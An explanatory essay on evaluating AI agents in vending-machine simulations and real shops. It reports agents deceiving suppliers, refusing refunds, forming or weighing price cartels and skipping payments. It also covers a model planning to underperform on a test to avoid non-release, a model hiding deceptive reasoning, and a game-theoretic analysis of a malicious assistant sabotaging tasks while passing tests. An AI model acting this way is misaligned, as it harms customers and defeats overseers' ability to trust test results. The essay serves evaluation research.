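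Models did not need to lie or collude to do well. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest solo balance, never lied. In the September Arena round, none of the three models colluded, though all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

How much these lies show about strategic reasoning depends on whether the simulated suppliers can catch them. A false quote is risky if a supplier might ask to see an invoice or check with other suppliers. If no supplier ever checks, lying carries no risk, and an agent can do it without considering what the supplier knows. The same applies to refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. For someone studying shops with regular customers, refusing refunds is an exploit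 of the simulation if it never reduces the machine's later sales. Researchers could add suppliers who check quotes and customers who stop buying after being refused a refund, tell the agents about both, and see which models change their behaviour.

The agents' instructions matter too, as the objective did in the nuclear crises. According to the Sky News report *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026), the model's instructions in the benchmark were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. A model that lies to a supplier may be following that phrase more literally than a shop owner would want. Running the same simulated year with an instruction to obey the law would help distinguish a tendency to cheat from a tendency to take such phrases literally.

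### When the agent thinks its customers aren't real

Some agents in Vending-Bench wrote that they were in a simulation. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 realised this. Andon Labs records that Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as market stabilisation.

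Opus 4.8 was inconsistent about whether the rules allowed collusion. Once, it noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and that no rule seemed to forbid price coordination, so it went ahead. Another time, it decided that colluding was "probably against the rules" and declined. Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 refused out of fear of consequences, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons for refusing.

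These remarks make bad conduct harder to interpret. People who bluff in poker can be honest in business, and a model that believes no customer exists may regard a cartel as a move in a game. It might then behave much better in a real shop. But it might also mistake a real shop for a simulation, because a model that reads about its customers only in text messages has little evidence either way. A shop owner would therefore want to know what the model does when it is unsure whether the shop is real.

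Good conduct also becomes harder to interpret. An agent that refuses to join a cartel because it expects the simulation to punish cartels may join one where it expects no punishment. Its refusal is then evidence of what it believes about the test, but only weak evidence of how it would treat customers.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this second worry into a general argument that a test is useful only if a system's behaviour during the test helps predict its behaviour afterwards. This condition can fail if the system has goals its developers don't want, can plan, and understands its situation well enough to recognise a test. They compare such a failure to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and temporarily made cars run cleaner.

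In another reported case, Claude 3.7 took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that the situation might be a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Someone who saw only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

To analyse such cases, Kovařík and colleagues set up a game between an evaluator and an AI that may be malicious. The evaluator tests one copy of the AI and releases the AI into the world only if that copy behaves well. A malicious AI that can tell the test from the real world behaves well in the test and badly after release. If it can't, it risks doing in the test whatever it would do after release.

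Their coding-assistant example from the first section shows how much this matters. Before testing, the assistant is equally likely to be malicious or not. It takes 1,000 tests, then does 10,000 real tasks after release. Suppose it is malicious and wants to sabotage as many real tasks as possible, but can't distinguish them from tests. Its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks.

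| Malicious assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance of malice after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of tasks whatever happens | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Plans ahead but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% |
| Plans ahead and recognises tests | 100% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the company learns nothing from a thousand clean tests. Running more wouldn't help, but making the tests indistinguishable from real tasks would.

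The vending business is more complicated because an agent that recognises the simulation may behave worse or better than it would outside it. Detail helps only if it removes the signs of a test. A demand formula with identical conditions in every period looks artificial, but a simulation with a year of plausible emails can also contain giveaways, such as a tool for reporting other agents to a management that never acts.

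Counting an agent's remarks about simulations doesn't reliably measure its awareness of being in one. An agent can hold a belief without writing it down, and Kovařík and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning, learned to hide the signs and kept misbehaving. A remark can also be an excuse for something the agent would have done anyway, and Andon Labs interprets much of Fable 5's reasoning this way.

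Changing what the agents believe would be more informative. Researchers could tell one group that the customers are invented and another that the orders go to a real shop, then compare how often each group colludes. Separately, they could tell some agents that management fines cartels and others that management ignores them, to see whether a model refuses to collude only when it expects a fine. A capable model may not believe these instructions, so researchers would also have to check what it believes after reading them.

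### Real shops

Another check is to let agents trade with real people. In Project Vend, Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine in its office. According to a Sky News report republished by Radio Royal, the experiment failed because Claude kept making things up and once promised to meet customers in person.

This is very different from the ruthless trading in the Arena. But the Claude that ran the office machine was an earlier model, so the contrast doesn't show that models behave worse in simulations. A fair comparison would put the same model in both settings with the same instructions. It would also have to account for differences between the customers, since employees of an AI company may be more likely than tourists in San Francisco to try to confuse the model.

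Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than $14,000 in sales. AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could request items on Slack. These machines are good for testing whether an agent refuses refunds or invents quotes when dealing with real people. They are less useful for testing whether agents form cartels, because they stood in different offices, while the machines in the Arena are side by side.

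Anthropic's Project Deal comes closer to the Arena in one respect, since Claude agents bargained with each other over employees' real belongings. But personal belongings are mostly one-off items. A seller with a single bicycle has no price to maintain the following week and no chance to punish a rival for undercutting it, so even honest bargaining there would be weak evidence of how the same agents would behave if they ran competing vending machines on the same street.
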